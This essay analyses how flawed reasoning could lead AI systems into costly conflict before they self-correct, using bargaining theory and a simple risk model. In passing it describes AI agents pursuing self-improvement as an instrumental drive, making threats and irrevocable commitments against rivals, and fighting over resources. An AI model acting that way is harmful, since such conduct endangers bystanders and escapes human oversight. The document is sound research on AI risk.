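# Conflict through misperception between AI systems that are not yet ideally rational

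## What is conflict through misperception, and what would an ideally rational agent do differently?

Conflict through misperception is conflict that breaks out because at least one party misjudged its rival or itself, and that error could have been corrected by sounder reasoning from the same evidence. Historians and political scientists have studied it mainly in wars between states, whose leaders have often overrated their armies or misread an opponent's aims. The same question now arises for AI systems that act for companies, for governments or on objectives of their own, and that may become able to seriously harm one another and everyone else. Some people expect that highly advanced systems would not fight by mistake, since a system able to improve itself would remove the flaws that cause mistakes. How reassuring that is depends on which fights count as mistakes, and the tools for deciding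 this come mostly from the theory of war.

### Why fighting is a puzzle

Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, calls a conflict costly when there was another possible outcome that all the agents involved would prefer. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work.) This definition covers a lawsuit that uses up the disputed inheritance as well as a war, and Clifton concedes that it does not single out the catastrophic cases. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, define conflict about as broadly and include the exhaustion of a shared natural resource. A confrontation is a dispute in which at least one party could start a costly conflict, whether or not one follows.

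The political scientist Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that to explain why rational parties fight, we must explain why they would prefer war to every deal on offer. Fighting destroys something whoever wins, so the two sides could have settled on terms that reflect the likely result and shared what the fighting would have destroyed. The common explanation, that each side thought victory worth the losses, covers only why a side might prefer war to the present state of affairs.

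Suppose two AI agents, A and B, dispute a resource worth 100 to each of them, such as a block of computing capacity. A fight costs each of them 10, the winner takes everything, and each wins with probability 0.5. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 to each. If they instead split the resource so that A gets more than 40 and less than 60, B also gets more than 40, and both do better than by fighting. Fearon calls this range of splits the bargaining range. Its width, 20, equals their combined cost of fighting.

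In general, if A wins with probability p, the prize is worth V and the costs of fighting are cA and cB, the acceptable splits give A between pV − cA and pV + cB. A lopsided balance of power shifts this range but doesn't eliminate it. If A would win nine times in ten, the acceptable splits give A between 80 and 100, and B gets less because it is weaker.

The result rests on three assumptions, none of which Fearon thinks is especially strong. The first is that there is some true probability of victory, and the parties know that there is. The second is that neither party likes gambling for its own sake. The third is that they can divide the prize finely enough, or make up the difference with something else. An indivisible prize, such as a throne, could in principle make war rational, but the parties can usually avoid this with side payments or lotteries. The result doesn't cover an agent that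 values its rival's suffering for its own sake, because there may be no settlement that agent prefers to fighting. Clifton thinks such an extreme case is unlikely, though milder spite would still narrow the range of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting.

Although this range almost always exists, Fearon finds two main ways in which rational parties can still fail to agree on a deal within it. One is private information together with a reason to hide it. Each side knows things about its own forces and its own willingness to fight that the other does not. They would find a deal if they pooled what they knew, but each bargains better by seeming stronger than it is, so the other has little reason to believe what it hears. In Fearon's basic model, an announcement that one side loses nothing by making does not change the risk of war, at least in every equilibrium in which the other side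 does not choose its demands at random. When a party cannot learn how willing its rival is to fight, a larger demand brings more if the rival gives way but also makes war more likely, so the best demand often carries some risk of war.

His example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much a decade of reform had improved its army. It could not simply tell the Russians this, because they would have had no reason to believe it, and explaining how Japan planned to win might have spoiled the plan.

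The other way is an inability to commit. Both parties may know everything and see a deal that suits them, but one of them would have reason to break it later. Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.5 today and will be 0.9 next year, when A can reopen any split. A could then push B down to nothing. Both would prefer a deal that leaves B with 45 permanently to a fight today, but A would have no reason to keep that promise, so B may prefer to fight while the odds are even. Clifton adds a possibility that Fearon's framework rules out by assumption, in which each party commits in advance to a demand and the demands turn out to be incompatible.

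Nobody in any of these cases has to think badly.

### Misperception

Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, uses "misperception" for nearly any error that leaders make about the world or one another, including wrong forecasts of a policy's effects. The term therefore covers both a minister who reasons well from poor intelligence and one who ignores good intelligence. Determining what better reasoning could fix requires separating these cases, and Jervis provides a way to do so. One can judge a belief by its outcome, meaning whether it proved true, or by its process, meaning how reasonable it was given what people knew at the time. For example, Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, judged Hitler correctly soon after 1933, but Jervis doubts that he had reasoned better, or from more evidence, than the military officials who disagreed with him.

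From here on, this report uses the narrower sense of misperception, which depends on how the mistaken belief was formed. A reasoning flaw is a systematic error in forming beliefs or choosing actions, such as overconfidence, that better reasoning on the same evidence would remove. A misperception is a mistaken belief, caused by a reasoning flaw, about a rival's strength, intentions or likely response, or about the agent's own position.

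Fearon draws a similar distinction when he asks how two sides could both expect to win. Emotional commitments might bias their estimates, the world might be so complicated that analysts with the same information reach different conclusions, or each side might have information the other lacks. Fearon takes from the economist John Harsanyi the principle that rational agents with the same information about an uncertain event should hold the same beliefs about it, so only the third explanation is consistent with full rationality in the strict sense. The second is a case of bounded rationality, in which the problem is too complex for the agent's reasoning. Like pride or anger, a limit on how much complexity an agent can handle can therefore be a flaw if it makes the agent's estimates wrong in some regular way.

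A and B have the same evidence, which supports even odds, but each tends to overrate itself and believes its own chance of winning is 0.65, meaning only that it acts on that estimate. Each therefore values a fight at 0.65 × 100 − 10 = 55 and won't accept less. Their demands total 110, but there is only 100 to divide, so they fight. At the true odds, each can expect 40 from the fight, less than the 50 it would have received from an even split.

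This is mutual optimism, a state in which the rivals' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 100%. A little of it does no harm. A will accept no less than pA × V − cA, and B no less than pB × V − cB, where pA and pB are each agent's estimate of its own chance. A deal is impossible when the two minimum demands together exceed V, which rearranges to

pA + pB − 1 > (cA + cB) / V.

The left side is the excess optimism, and the right side is the joint cost of fighting as a share of the prize. In the example, 0.30 exceeds 0.20. The table keeps the prize at 100 and the costs at 10 each.

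| A's estimate of its own chance | B's estimate of its own chance | Least A accepts | Least B accepts | What A can receive in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 40 | 40 | 40 to 60 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 45 | 45 | 45 to 55 |
| 0.65 | 0.65 | 55 | 55 | no deal |
| 0.85 | 0.50 | 75 | 40 | no deal |

In the last row, B has the odds exactly right but still fights, because A will leave it at most 25 and fighting is worth 40 to B. One badly overconfident party is enough to cause a fight, even when the other judges the odds correctly.

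By the same condition, optimism matters less when fighting costs more. If the cost of a fight rose to 30 each, the two estimates would have to add up to more than 1.6 to close the bargaining range, which for two equally confident agents means above 0.8 each. Once the joint costs reach the value of the prize, optimism about winning cannot close the range alone. But agents can also underestimate the costs. Jervis notes that all the participants in the First World War had expected it to be short, and he thinks they might well have held back had they foreseen four years of it. He reasons differently about nuclear war. Both sides know that it would be ruinous, so the errors that led to past wars would hardly be enough to cause one. He sees more danger in a mistaken belief that war is coming regardless, which can make striking first look like the lesser evil.

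The parties can end up fighting even if they agree about who would win. Suppose A and B agree on even odds, but A thinks a fight would cost B 30 when it would really cost 10. A expects B to accept anything above 20, so it demands 75, leaving B 25. B fights because it expects 40 from fighting. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. Fearon replies that uncertainty about the other side's willingness to fight can be enough. Whether A's error is a misperception depends on how A came by it, though the fight looks the same from outside either way. If A had the figures and misjudged them, the error is a misperception. If B concealed its costs and A took a sensible gamble, this is Fearon's problem of private information.

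Jervis thinks states overestimate each other's hostility more often than they underestimate it. Leaders who mean no harm assume that others know this, so they mistake defensive reactions for aggression. When American troops moved towards the Yalu River during the Korean War, Secretary of State Dean Acheson was confident that the Chinese understood the troops were no threat to them. China intervened, and American leaders attributed this to unremitting hostility.

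It is harder to say how much actual war comes from flawed reasoning. Jervis concludes that misperception almost always accompanies war, but his broad sense of the term includes honest ignorance, and an error that accompanies a war need not have caused it. He thinks the Second World War would have happened even if both sides had seen each other accurately, since each preferred fighting to the concessions that peace required. Scholars also study wars more than they study peaceful relationships, so they have few peaceful cases for comparison. Fearon, whose theory deliberately sets irrationality aside, argues that rational leaders who meet unexpected firmness should conclude that the adversary may be stronger than they had thought. He knew of no clear instance of leaders reasoning this way in a crisis, and he allows that bounded rationality may explain disagreements about relative power better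 than secrets do.

### Ideal rationality and the transition

An ideally rational agent reasons without error from the available evidence and chooses the action with the highest expected value. Clifton counts an agent as rational if it maximises expected utility by its own beliefs. The two agents who each put their chances at 0.65 are rational in this sense, because refusing anything under 55 is correct given what they believe, but they fall short of the ideal because they made an error in forming those beliefs.

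Ideally rational agents with the same evidence would arrive at the same odds. Their two estimates would add up to one, and the full bargaining range would be open to them. Where their evidence differed, each would treat the other's conduct as further evidence. A rival prepared to fight rather than take less than 55 may have information the other agent lacks, and an estimate of 0.65 that ignores this is probably too high. The mathematician Robert Aumann showed that rational agents cannot "agree to disagree": if they began from the same assumptions, and it is common knowledge between them that both are rational and what odds each assigns, the odds must match.

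An ideally rational agent can still be wrong about the facts. Suppose B has hidden half its forces. A has allowed for that possibility but still estimates from its evidence that it has a 0.65 chance of winning, when the true chance is 0.35. B knows the truth, so it puts its own chance at 0.65. A learns nothing from B's warnings, because a weak B would issue the same ones. Each side demands 55 and they fight, with the same numbers as before, though neither has made an error in reasoning.

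Better reasoning removes one source of error, but it does not supply missing information or make promises binding. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that suitably robust AI systems could be less prone than people to the errors of judgement that make human conflicts worse. They also point out that when bargaining fails because each side gains by keeping secrets, the cause is incentives rather than a lack of ability, so general progress in AI may not solve the problem.

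Self-correction is when an AI system finds and removes reasoning flaws in itself or its successors. The term does not cover flaws removed by human developers. The transition is the period in which AI systems can cause serious conflict but still have reasoning flaws that could contribute to it. It has no fixed dates, and a system could be far better than any person at mathematics and still be in it. There is no transition if those flaws disappear before AI systems can do serious harm, but Clifton raises the possibility that the ability to do harm comes first. As the table's last row suggests, the transition can continue between two rivals after one of them no longer has these flaws, because the other's overconfidence can still close the range.

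Could misperception lead AI systems into harmful conflict before anyone fixes the flaws responsible? How serious is that danger, if that period may be short but some conflicts cannot be undone?

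## Why might self-improving agents be expected to stop fighting by mistake?

The case for expecting conflict through misperception to die out doesn't require AI systems to be kind. A costly conflict leaves every party worse off than some settlement would have, so even a wholly selfish agent loses when it fights because of its own error. An agent that can rewrite its own reasoning can do something about that. The argument has three steps:

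1. Ideally rational agents do not fight through misperception.
2. Agents that can improve themselves have reason to become nearly ideally rational, whatever their goals.
3. As they do so, conflict through misperception therefore disappears.

Read strictly, step 1 is true by definition, because a misperception comes from a reasoning flaw and an ideally rational agent has none. But such agents might still be mutually optimistic because each has reasoned well from different evidence, and a fight between them would be as destructive as any other. Two theorems give some reason to think that rational agents would notice their disagreement and correct for it, which would make step 1 more than a matter of definition.

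### Why rational agents would correct their optimism

Under Aumann's 1976 theorem, rational agents cannot agree to disagree about the probability of an event if two conditions hold. First, they must have a common prior, meaning that they would assign the same probabilities if they had the same information. Second, their current probabilities for the event must be common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows its own, and so on.

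An example shows how two agents with different information can come to agree. Suppose there are four equally likely situations, and A would beat B in the first and the fourth. A can tell only whether the situation is one of the first two or one of the last two. B can tell only whether it is the fourth. In fact it is the first. A knows it is one of the first two, so it puts its chance of winning at 1/2. B has ruled out the fourth, and A wins in only one of the other three, so B puts A's chance at 1/3 and its own at 2/3. The agents' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 1, which is mutual optimism. With a prize of 100 and a fight that costs each of them 5, A would accept no less than 45 and B no less than about 62. These add up to more than the prize, so they could not make a deal.

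Each now honestly states its estimate of A's chance. B says 1/3, which rules out the fourth situation. A had already ruled that out, so it still says 1/2. From A's unchanged answer, B can infer that the situation is not the third, because A would then have worked out the situation from B's answer and put its own chance at zero. B therefore moves to 1/2. They now agree, although neither has told the other what it saw.

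The general proof averages the event's probability over all the situations consistent with what is common knowledge. A's information divides these situations into groups, and A gives the event the same probability, x, in every group, so A's average over all the situations is also x. B's information divides the same situations into different groups, and B gives the event probability y in each, so B's average is y. If A and B have a common prior, the two averages are the same, so x equals y.

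*Mutual Optimism and War* (Fey and Ramsay 2007) extends this kind of reasoning from beliefs to the decision to fight. In its opening example, Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own result. They then announce at the same time whether they want to play. If both do, the player with the higher roll gains 1, the other loses 1, a tie gives both 0, and each player pays a fee of less than 1/6. A player who considers only their own roll will play on a 4, 5 or 6.

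But Alice's decision to play matters only when Bob also agrees, and Bob agrees only if he rolls a 4 or more. A 4 can then at best tie, so both should decline with a 4. Each now expects to meet a 5 or a 6, and a 5 cannot beat either, so both should decline with a 5 too. If they play only with a 6, they will tie and pay the fee for nothing, so neither ever plays, whatever the roll.

Fey and Ramsay assume that war starts only if both sides stand firm. If either side prefers to settle, they settle on terms that may depend on the real balance of strength but not on who backed down. Fey and Ramsay also assume that the sides share a common prior, draw every inference their information allows, and can both see when war is about to happen. They prove that no equilibrium contains a war under these conditions.

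Suppose there were some situations in which the two sides would fight. Since war is public, each side knows when it is in one of them. It is willing to fight only if its chance of winning, minus its costs, is at least the share it expects from a settlement. This is true whatever private information it has in those situations, so it is also true on average across all of them. The next step is to add the two sides together. Their chances of winning sum to 1, and so do their shares in a settlement, which gives

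1 ≥ 1 + A's average cost of fighting + B's average cost of fighting.

If fighting costs anything, this is false, so there can be no such situations.

The result still holds for agents with some reasoning flaws. Fey and Ramsay show that it applies to leaders who ignore bad news, or who fail to notice what the absence of a warning implies, as long as they never rule out the true situation and their errors follow a certain orderly pattern. Outside those limits, both sides may choose to fight.

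They also prove that any game between agents with such flaws has an equivalent in which the agents process information perfectly but start from different priors. Two AI systems that reason flawlessly from different starting assumptions could therefore act just like two flawed ones. Harsanyi's principle rules this out, but separately built systems may not satisfy it, and error-free reasoning alone does not give them a common prior.

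### Does this rule out war between rational agents?

In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), Slantchev and Tarar do not dispute the proof, but they object that the model lets one side impose peace on a rival that would rather fight. Suppose A and B are contesting a prize worth 100. Each would win a fight half the time and would lose 25 in the fighting, win or lose, so fighting is worth 25 to each. The settlement gives A 80 and B 20. B would rather fight, but if A chooses to settle, B has to take the 20. Neither side has any private information, so the peace cannot come from agents correcting their beliefs.

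Fey and Ramsay offered an intuitive version of their result, in which the two sides have a hotline. If both knew that war was coming, at least one would call with an offer that the other would accept. Slantchev and Tarar build a model with a permanent hotline and find that the side content with the present division keeps calling and never concedes, because its rival cannot start a war while the calls continue. They think real crises have deadlines, and that the threat of war at the deadline makes concessions worthwhile.

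In the model they prefer, one side makes a single offer, and the other accepts it or fights. For example, A might make an offer to B over a prize worth 100, when fighting would cost each side 10. B knows whether it is strong, with a 0.75 chance of winning, or weak, with a 0.25 chance, but A does not. B accepts any offer that at least matches its expected gain from fighting, which is 65 if it is strong and 15 if it is weak. A can offer 65 and keep 35 for certain. If it offers 15, it keeps 85 when B is weak and gets an expected 15 from fighting when B is strong. If A thinks the two types are equally likely, the low offer is worth 50 on average, so A makes it and ends up fighting if B is strong. The low offer is better for A unless it thinks the chance that B is strong is above about 0.71.

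Slantchev and Tarar also explain why a theorem about agreement applies poorly to a crisis. Accepting a risky trade reveals confidence, because a weak trader has nothing to gain by accepting, but a threat to fight reveals much less, because a weak party also gains if the threat works. In the example with four situations, the agents reached agreement only because both stated their figures honestly, and a party bargaining over a prize has reason not to be honest.

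Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, argue that mutual optimism is not a valid explanation of war. They say that when either side can start a war alone, war can occur without mutual optimism, and mutual optimism does not always lead to war. The dispute is partly about what should count as a war caused by mutual optimism.

Neither side blames these wars on bad reasoning. A's low offer is a sensible gamble on something that B knows and A doesn't, which is Fearon's problem of private information. The reply by Slantchev and Tarar therefore doesn't refute step 1. But it weakens the more hopeful idea that sound reasoning would also end fights between parties with different evidence, at least when one of them can force a decision and neither can prove its strength.

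### Why an agent would repair its own reasoning

The claim that self-improving agents have reason to become nearly rational owes much to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he argues that goal-seeking systems of almost any design would be driven to improve themselves and to approximate rational economic behaviour. An agent with a goal chooses the actions most likely to achieve it. Most actions help once, but an improvement to the agent's own reasoning helps with everything it does afterwards. This holds whether the agent wants to win at chess or make money.

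In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk he gave in March 2008, Omohundro (2009) explains how irrationality exposes an agent to avoidable losses. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles, spending time and energy on every leg without ending up better off by their own standards. A rival could profit by charging for each trip. A rival could also exploit inconsistent beliefs about probabilities by offering a set of bets that each look attractive but together guarantee a loss. He says that, according to a theorem in economics, an agent can be safe from all such losses only if it behaves as though it were maximising expected utility, with beliefs that it updates on the evidence in the standard way.

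Rivals therefore push one another towards rationality. In markets, competitors find a firm's mistakes and take its money, and in nature, competing species do something similar. But these pressures correct only the mistakes that competitors are currently exploiting, as Omohundro said of evolution in a November 2007 talk. He thinks this is why people behave very rationally in situations common in their evolutionary past and make systematic mistakes in new ones.

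An agent that can inspect and modify itself can look for weaknesses that a rival might one day exploit and repair them in advance. This matters a great deal for conflict because the first serious confrontations between advanced AI systems would be new situations, and no competitor would previously have punished the particular errors that mattered in them. Selection would therefore have had no chance to remove those errors, so agents would probably have to foresee them to remove them beforehand.

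However, this argument doesn't rule out overconfidence. An agent is open to guaranteed losses only if its preferences or probabilities are inconsistent, and an overconfident agent's can be consistent. If an agent puts its chance of winning at 0.65 and its rival's at 0.35, its probabilities add up to 1, so nobody can get it to accept a set of bets on the fight that is certain to lose money, however wrong the 0.65 is. A better-informed rival could still win money from it on average, but the theorem covers only certain losses.

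Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that some intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal, so we should expect many kinds of intelligent agent to pursue them. One is cognitive enhancement, because better reasoning tends to produce better decisions, which make the agent more likely to get what it wants. This reason for self-improvement also applies to judging one's own strength, since an accurate estimate is useful to any agent that may have to choose between fighting and settling.

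Bostrom limits the claim in several ways. An agent that never expects to meet a clever bookmaker loses little by having some inconsistent beliefs, and may save effort by keeping them. An agent with access to good advice has less need to be clever itself. He also mentions the sea squirt larva, which digests part of its own brain after attaching itself permanently to a rock. By contrast, an agent with very ambitious goals and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence would value cognitive enhancement very highly. Agents competing for a decisive lead are therefore likely to have a strong motive to correct themselves, and they also have the most to fight over.

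### What repair costs

Omohundro says that a self-improving system will have an incentive to eliminate all its irrationalities "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". Finding a flaw and testing a correction both take computing power and time. He also expects an agent to study itself carefully before changing anything, because accidentally altering its goals would ruin its whole future by its present standards. An agent that weighs the resources needed for repairs against their benefits will leave some flaws in place, and will be right to do so by its own standards.

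In the earlier example of mutual optimism, each agent loses 10 through overconfidence, the difference between its payoffs from an even split and from fighting. If an agent expects a 1% chance of one such dispute, removing the flaw is worth 0.1, and a repair that requires giving up more than that isn't worth making. The agent counts harm to bystanders only if it cares about them. But a repair lasts, so an agent that expects many disputes over a long life has much more reason to make one.

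The agent also has to use its current reasoning to estimate the benefit of correcting that reasoning. Its overconfidence makes fighting look better than agreeing to a split, so it sees no harm from the flaw.

Even an agent willing to devote a lot of resources to the task could not become ideally rational in every respect, because exact planning takes too much computation. Suppose an agent must plan over N moments, and at each one it receives one of S possible observations and takes one of A possible actions. There are S^N possible observation sequences and A^N possible action sequences, each N moments long, so checking every combination takes on the order of N·S^N·A^N steps.

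Exact planning with ten possible observations, ten possible actions and ten moments takes 10^21 steps, which a machine that performs 10^18 steps a second would finish in about 17 minutes. With twenty moments, the total rises to 2 × 10^41 steps, and the same machine would need more than 400,000 times the age of the universe. Real problems involve far more than ten possible observations. Faster hardware therefore lets an agent plan exactly only slightly further ahead, and beyond that it has to use shortcuts.

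Omohundro acknowledges this and calls rational behaviour under computational limits the central practical question. This is why step 2 includes the word "nearly". A shortcut need not cause conflict, since its errors may be small or unsystematic. But exact planning takes so much computation that no agent can avoid shortcuts entirely, and it may use some of them to reason about its rivals.

### How far does the pressure reach?

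In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2023) questions whether the wish to avoid exploitation would lead advanced AI systems to maximise expected utility. An agent acts as if it maximises expected utility when its preferences satisfy four conditions, and the usual argument is that breaking any of them exposes the agent to a guaranteed loss. Bales finds no such argument for one of these conditions, continuity, which requires, roughly, that an agent will risk a bad outcome for a better prize if the risk is small enough. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some disaster and still pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk, which looks strange but doesn't guarantee a loss.

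His other objection is that immunity to exploitation may not be worth the effort. A weakness in an agent's preferences does harm only if someone knows about it and is willing and able to exploit it. Consistent preferences also don't protect an agent from a rival who lies, makes threats or uses better information. The effort spent on making preferences consistent could have gone into something more useful, such as a better understanding of financial markets.

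Strong competition can leave a well-known inconsistency in place, as Bales shows with the example of company boards. Firms face fierce competition, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even when each member's own preferences are consistent. Alice and Bob may prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol Y to Z, and Carol and Alice Z to X. Boards keep voting this way, presumably because the weakness seldom matters or because voting has other advantages. The comparison with self-improving agents is loose, since a board is not a single mind that can edit itself.

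On his account, the argument supports only the weaker claim that the risk of exploitation should push advanced systems closer to expected-utility maximisation than they would otherwise have been, especially in situations that are likely to arise and carry a serious danger of exploitation. A confrontation with a capable rival certainly carries that danger, but it may be rare, which would reduce the pressure to prepare for it.

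His criticism weakens the argument about conflict less than it might seem to, because agents can stop fighting by mistake without satisfying every condition of expected utility theory. An agent that gives up too much to avoid tiny risks may be harder to draw into a war. Satisfying all four conditions also doesn't prevent an agent from overrating its army. The flaws that matter are those that distort an agent's beliefs about its rival or itself, and agents have reason to remove them mainly because accurate beliefs are generally useful.

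A bolder version of the optimistic view, which the political scientist Allan Dafoe named the "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis", holds that sufficiently advanced AI systems would be extremely good at cooperating with one another. They might let each other inspect their code or audit their forces, so that a strong party could prove its strength. They might also find ways to make promises binding. If so, they could avoid many of the conflicts that better reasoning alone would not prevent, including the gamble in Slantchev and Tarar's model. But Hammond and colleagues' point about incentives applies here too, since a rival may still prefer to keep its secrets even when it can reveal them.

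The move to step 3 also requires that every party able to start a fight has made the relevant repairs, since a single overconfident party can be enough to cause conflict through misperception. An agent that has corrected itself can offer more generous terms to a rival that has not, but it won't concede more than it would lose by fighting.

With these qualifications, there is good reason to expect self-improving agents to fight by mistake less often as they improve. The argument doesn't establish how quickly this will happen, so an agent could have every reason to correct its overconfidence and still be overconfident when its first serious confrontation begins. Omohundro's 2007 talk gives 2020 or 2030 as the likely time for machines as powerful as the human brain, but he got those dates from a chart of growth in computing power, not from anything about exploitation or repair.

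## How does the timing of conflict weaken that argument?

The argument from self-improvement only covers what agents eventually become, so it doesn't rule out conflicts before then. An agent that is certain to lose its overconfidence within ten years, if it survives that long, can still start a ruinous war in the third year. This timing objection is compatible with the claims that self-improving agents tend towards ideal rationality and that ideally rational agents don't fight through misperception. It needs only two further claims, that AI systems may be able to start serious conflicts while they still have the flaws that cause mistakes, and that some of those conflicts do irreversible damage.

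The damage could be permanent in two ways. A war might destroy every agent that would otherwise have become rational. Or one side might survive, correct itself and never fight by mistake again. The optimistic prediction would then be true of every surviving agent, but the losing side, the bystanders and the resources the war used up would still be gone.

Mistaken conflicts would matter much less if the parties could always recover from them. Two agents fighting over a block of computing capacity could stop after the first losses, revise their estimates and divide what was left. A limited fight might even speed up correction, since an agent that loses to a rival it expected to beat has good evidence that it was overconfident. *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, considers whether agents could fight a limited war and then return to bargaining,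 but says that highly destructive weapons or irrevocable commitments might rule this out.

### Acting well after falling into a trap

Ending up rational is different from getting there safely, and a result about reinforcement learning makes this difference more precise. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. Researchers often assume that the agent can get from any situation to any other, and so can recover from every mistake. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) drop this assumption in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They study agents that are "asymptotically optimal" in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. In the strong version of this property, the gap between the reward the agent can expect and the most that any agent could expect from the same position shrinks to zero over time.

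This standard compares an agent with the best possible agent "from the same position". In a trap, where no action earns any reward, even the best possible agent would earn nothing, so a trapped agent counts as acting optimally. It fails a stricter standard, which compares it with what was possible from the beginning. The argument from self-improvement supports at most a guarantee of the weaker kind, that a surviving agent will eventually reason well from wherever its earlier mistakes have left it. People worried about conflict want something closer to the stricter standard.

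Cohen and colleagues also prove that asymptotic optimality is dangerous. An agent that must eventually do well in every environment has to keep trying every course of action. If it gives one up, there is some computable environment that looks exactly like the real one until the next attempt, which would bring the highest reward forever. Suppose one of these courses of action destroys the agent 1% of the time. The agent has about a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500. Given unlimited time, it will certainly either be destroyed or lose every recognisable opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. The theorem assumes that the real environment doesn't offer nearly maximal rewards forever.

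None of this proves that self-improving agents must fight. The theorem involves no rivals, and the agent dies because it explores endlessly, which has nothing to do with overconfidence. An agent that maximises expected reward by its own beliefs may stop exploring. In one of the paper's examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 1/2, while an uncertain action gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 after that, though the date may never come. Later rewards count for less. Trying the uncertain action once at the start raises the agent's expected average reward from 0.5 to 0.5875. After the action has failed at step 100, another try is worth at most about 0.46, so the agent sticks to the safe action.

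Help can also make exploration safer. Cohen and colleagues design an agent that explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions. The agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and consults the mentor less and less, but it is only as safe as the mentor's choices. The theorem also assumes unlimited time and a risk per attempt that never falls below some fixed level, whereas the transition might be short and its risks might shrink quickly.

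### Why the power to fight might come first

The timing objection depends on AI systems being able to do serious harm before they have corrected themselves. Clifton's account of conflict between rational agents gives two reasons to think they will be able to. Both apply to the early part of a multipolar takeoff, when several AI systems are rapidly gaining ability and none dominates.

Clifton suggests that two agents could deal with secrets by making copies of themselves, letting the copies inspect each other, and having them report back only what the agents need to know to strike a bargain. To prevent broken promises, the agents could build a joint successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. Either solution requires agents that can redesign themselves or build new agents to a specification.

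One reason is strategic pressure. The agents may be able to do this kind of redesign but find it slow and difficult, and an agent that spends a year making its successor easier to inspect may fall far behind a rival that spends the year getting stronger. In the earlier dispute over a prize worth 100, each side loses 10 by fighting and has an even chance of winning. Suppose that without redesign there is a 50% chance that A and B fight instead of splitting the prize equally. A then expects 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 40 = 45. Redesign would guarantee a settlement, but if the delay reduced A's chance of winning a fight to 0.4, a settlement in the middle of the bargaining range would give A only 40. A does better by skipping the redesign, even though it reasons perfectly and knows that a fight would be wasteful.

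The other reason is that early systems might be able to start destructive conflicts before they can design successors, examine a rival's inner workings or reflect on their own thinking well enough to foresee later conflicts. If so, Clifton argues, they may not be much better than people at overcoming secrecy and making promises that hold. Clifton does not estimate how likely the abilities are to arrive in this order.

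The risk of conflict may not fall steadily as AI systems improve. Clifton points out that becoming slightly better at making binding commitments could increase the losses from conflict, even if perfect commitment and disclosure would eliminate the problems of secrecy and broken promises. An agent whose threats are more believable may make more of them, and it will have to carry some of them out.

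### What reasoning flaws add

Clifton's analysis does not settle how well the agents formed their beliefs. Flawed reasoning can also lead the agents to fight, and it makes the remedies for secrecy less effective.

Disclosure would be enough if two agents fought only because each knew something the other didn't. But the two overconfident agents who each demanded 55 out of 100 already had the same evidence. Revealing everything would not stop them from fighting, because they would also need to interpret that evidence correctly.

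A flaw in one side's reasoning can also lead to conflict because the other side doesn't know whether the flaw exists. Suppose the odds are even and A reasons perfectly, but doesn't know whether B does. If B judges the odds correctly, it will accept 40. If B is overconfident and puts its chance at 0.6, it will accept nothing under 50. A can offer 50 and keep 50 for certain. If A offers 40 instead, it keeps 60 when B is realistic, but has to fight when B is overconfident, for an expected 40. Offering 40 is better for A whenever it thinks the chance that B is overconfident is below one half. The two sides may therefore fight even though A would have offered 50 if it had known about B's flaw. During the transition, a rational agent has to guess both how strong its rivals are and how well they reason.

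Overconfidence also adds to the strategic pressure against slow redesign. An agent that expects more from a fight than from an even split won't accept any delay to guarantee the split.

But some flaws make peace easier. If A and B were both too pessimistic and each put its chance at 0.4, each would accept anything above 30, and the range of possible deals would widen from 20 to 40. The effect of timing depends on how often the remaining flaws push agents towards conflict.

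### How the risk adds up

A simple model shows how the speed of correction affects the total risk. All its inputs are invented, so it illustrates how the quantities are related and is not a forecast.

Suppose confrontations occur at random at an average rate of λ a year. At the start of the transition, each has a probability q0 of turning into a mistaken conflict, meaning a costly conflict that would not have happened without a misperception. As agents correct themselves this probability falls at a constant proportional rate r, so after t years it is q0·e^(−rt). The expected number of mistaken conflicts in a short period is the number of confrontations in that period multiplied by this probability. Adding up all the periods from the start onwards gives a total of λq0/r. If confrontations are independent of one another, the chance of at least one mistaken conflict is

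1 − exp(−λq0/r).

Models of catastrophe often use the same conversion from accumulated hazard to probability. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) gives the example of a hazard of 0.01 a month, which adds up to 0.12 over a year and means a probability of about 11%. The probability is slightly below 12% because a catastrophe can happen for the first time only once.

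The table assumes two confrontations a year and an initial error rate of 5%.

| How the error rate and confrontations change | Expected mistaken conflicts | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Errors halve every three months | 0.04 | 3.5% |
| Errors halve every year | 0.14 | 13% |
| Errors halve every four years | 0.58 | 44% |
| Errors halve every year, confrontations double every two years | 0.29 | 25% |
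| Errors halve every year but never fall below 0.1% (over a century) | 0.33 | 28% |

The agents in the first four rows all approach perfect reliability, as the argument from self-improvement predicts. But that prediction implies only that r is greater than zero, and whether the risk is small or large depends on r. The risk is also greatest early on. If errors halve every year and confrontations arrive at a steady rate, half of the expected mistaken conflicts occur in the first year and three quarters in the first two.

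If confrontations become more frequent at rate g, the total becomes λq0/(r − g), provided that errors shrink faster than confrontations multiply. If both change at the same rate, the expected number of mistaken conflicts stays at 0.1 a year indefinitely. The chance of at least one is then 63% over ten years and approaches 100% over longer periods, even though each confrontation is safer than the last.

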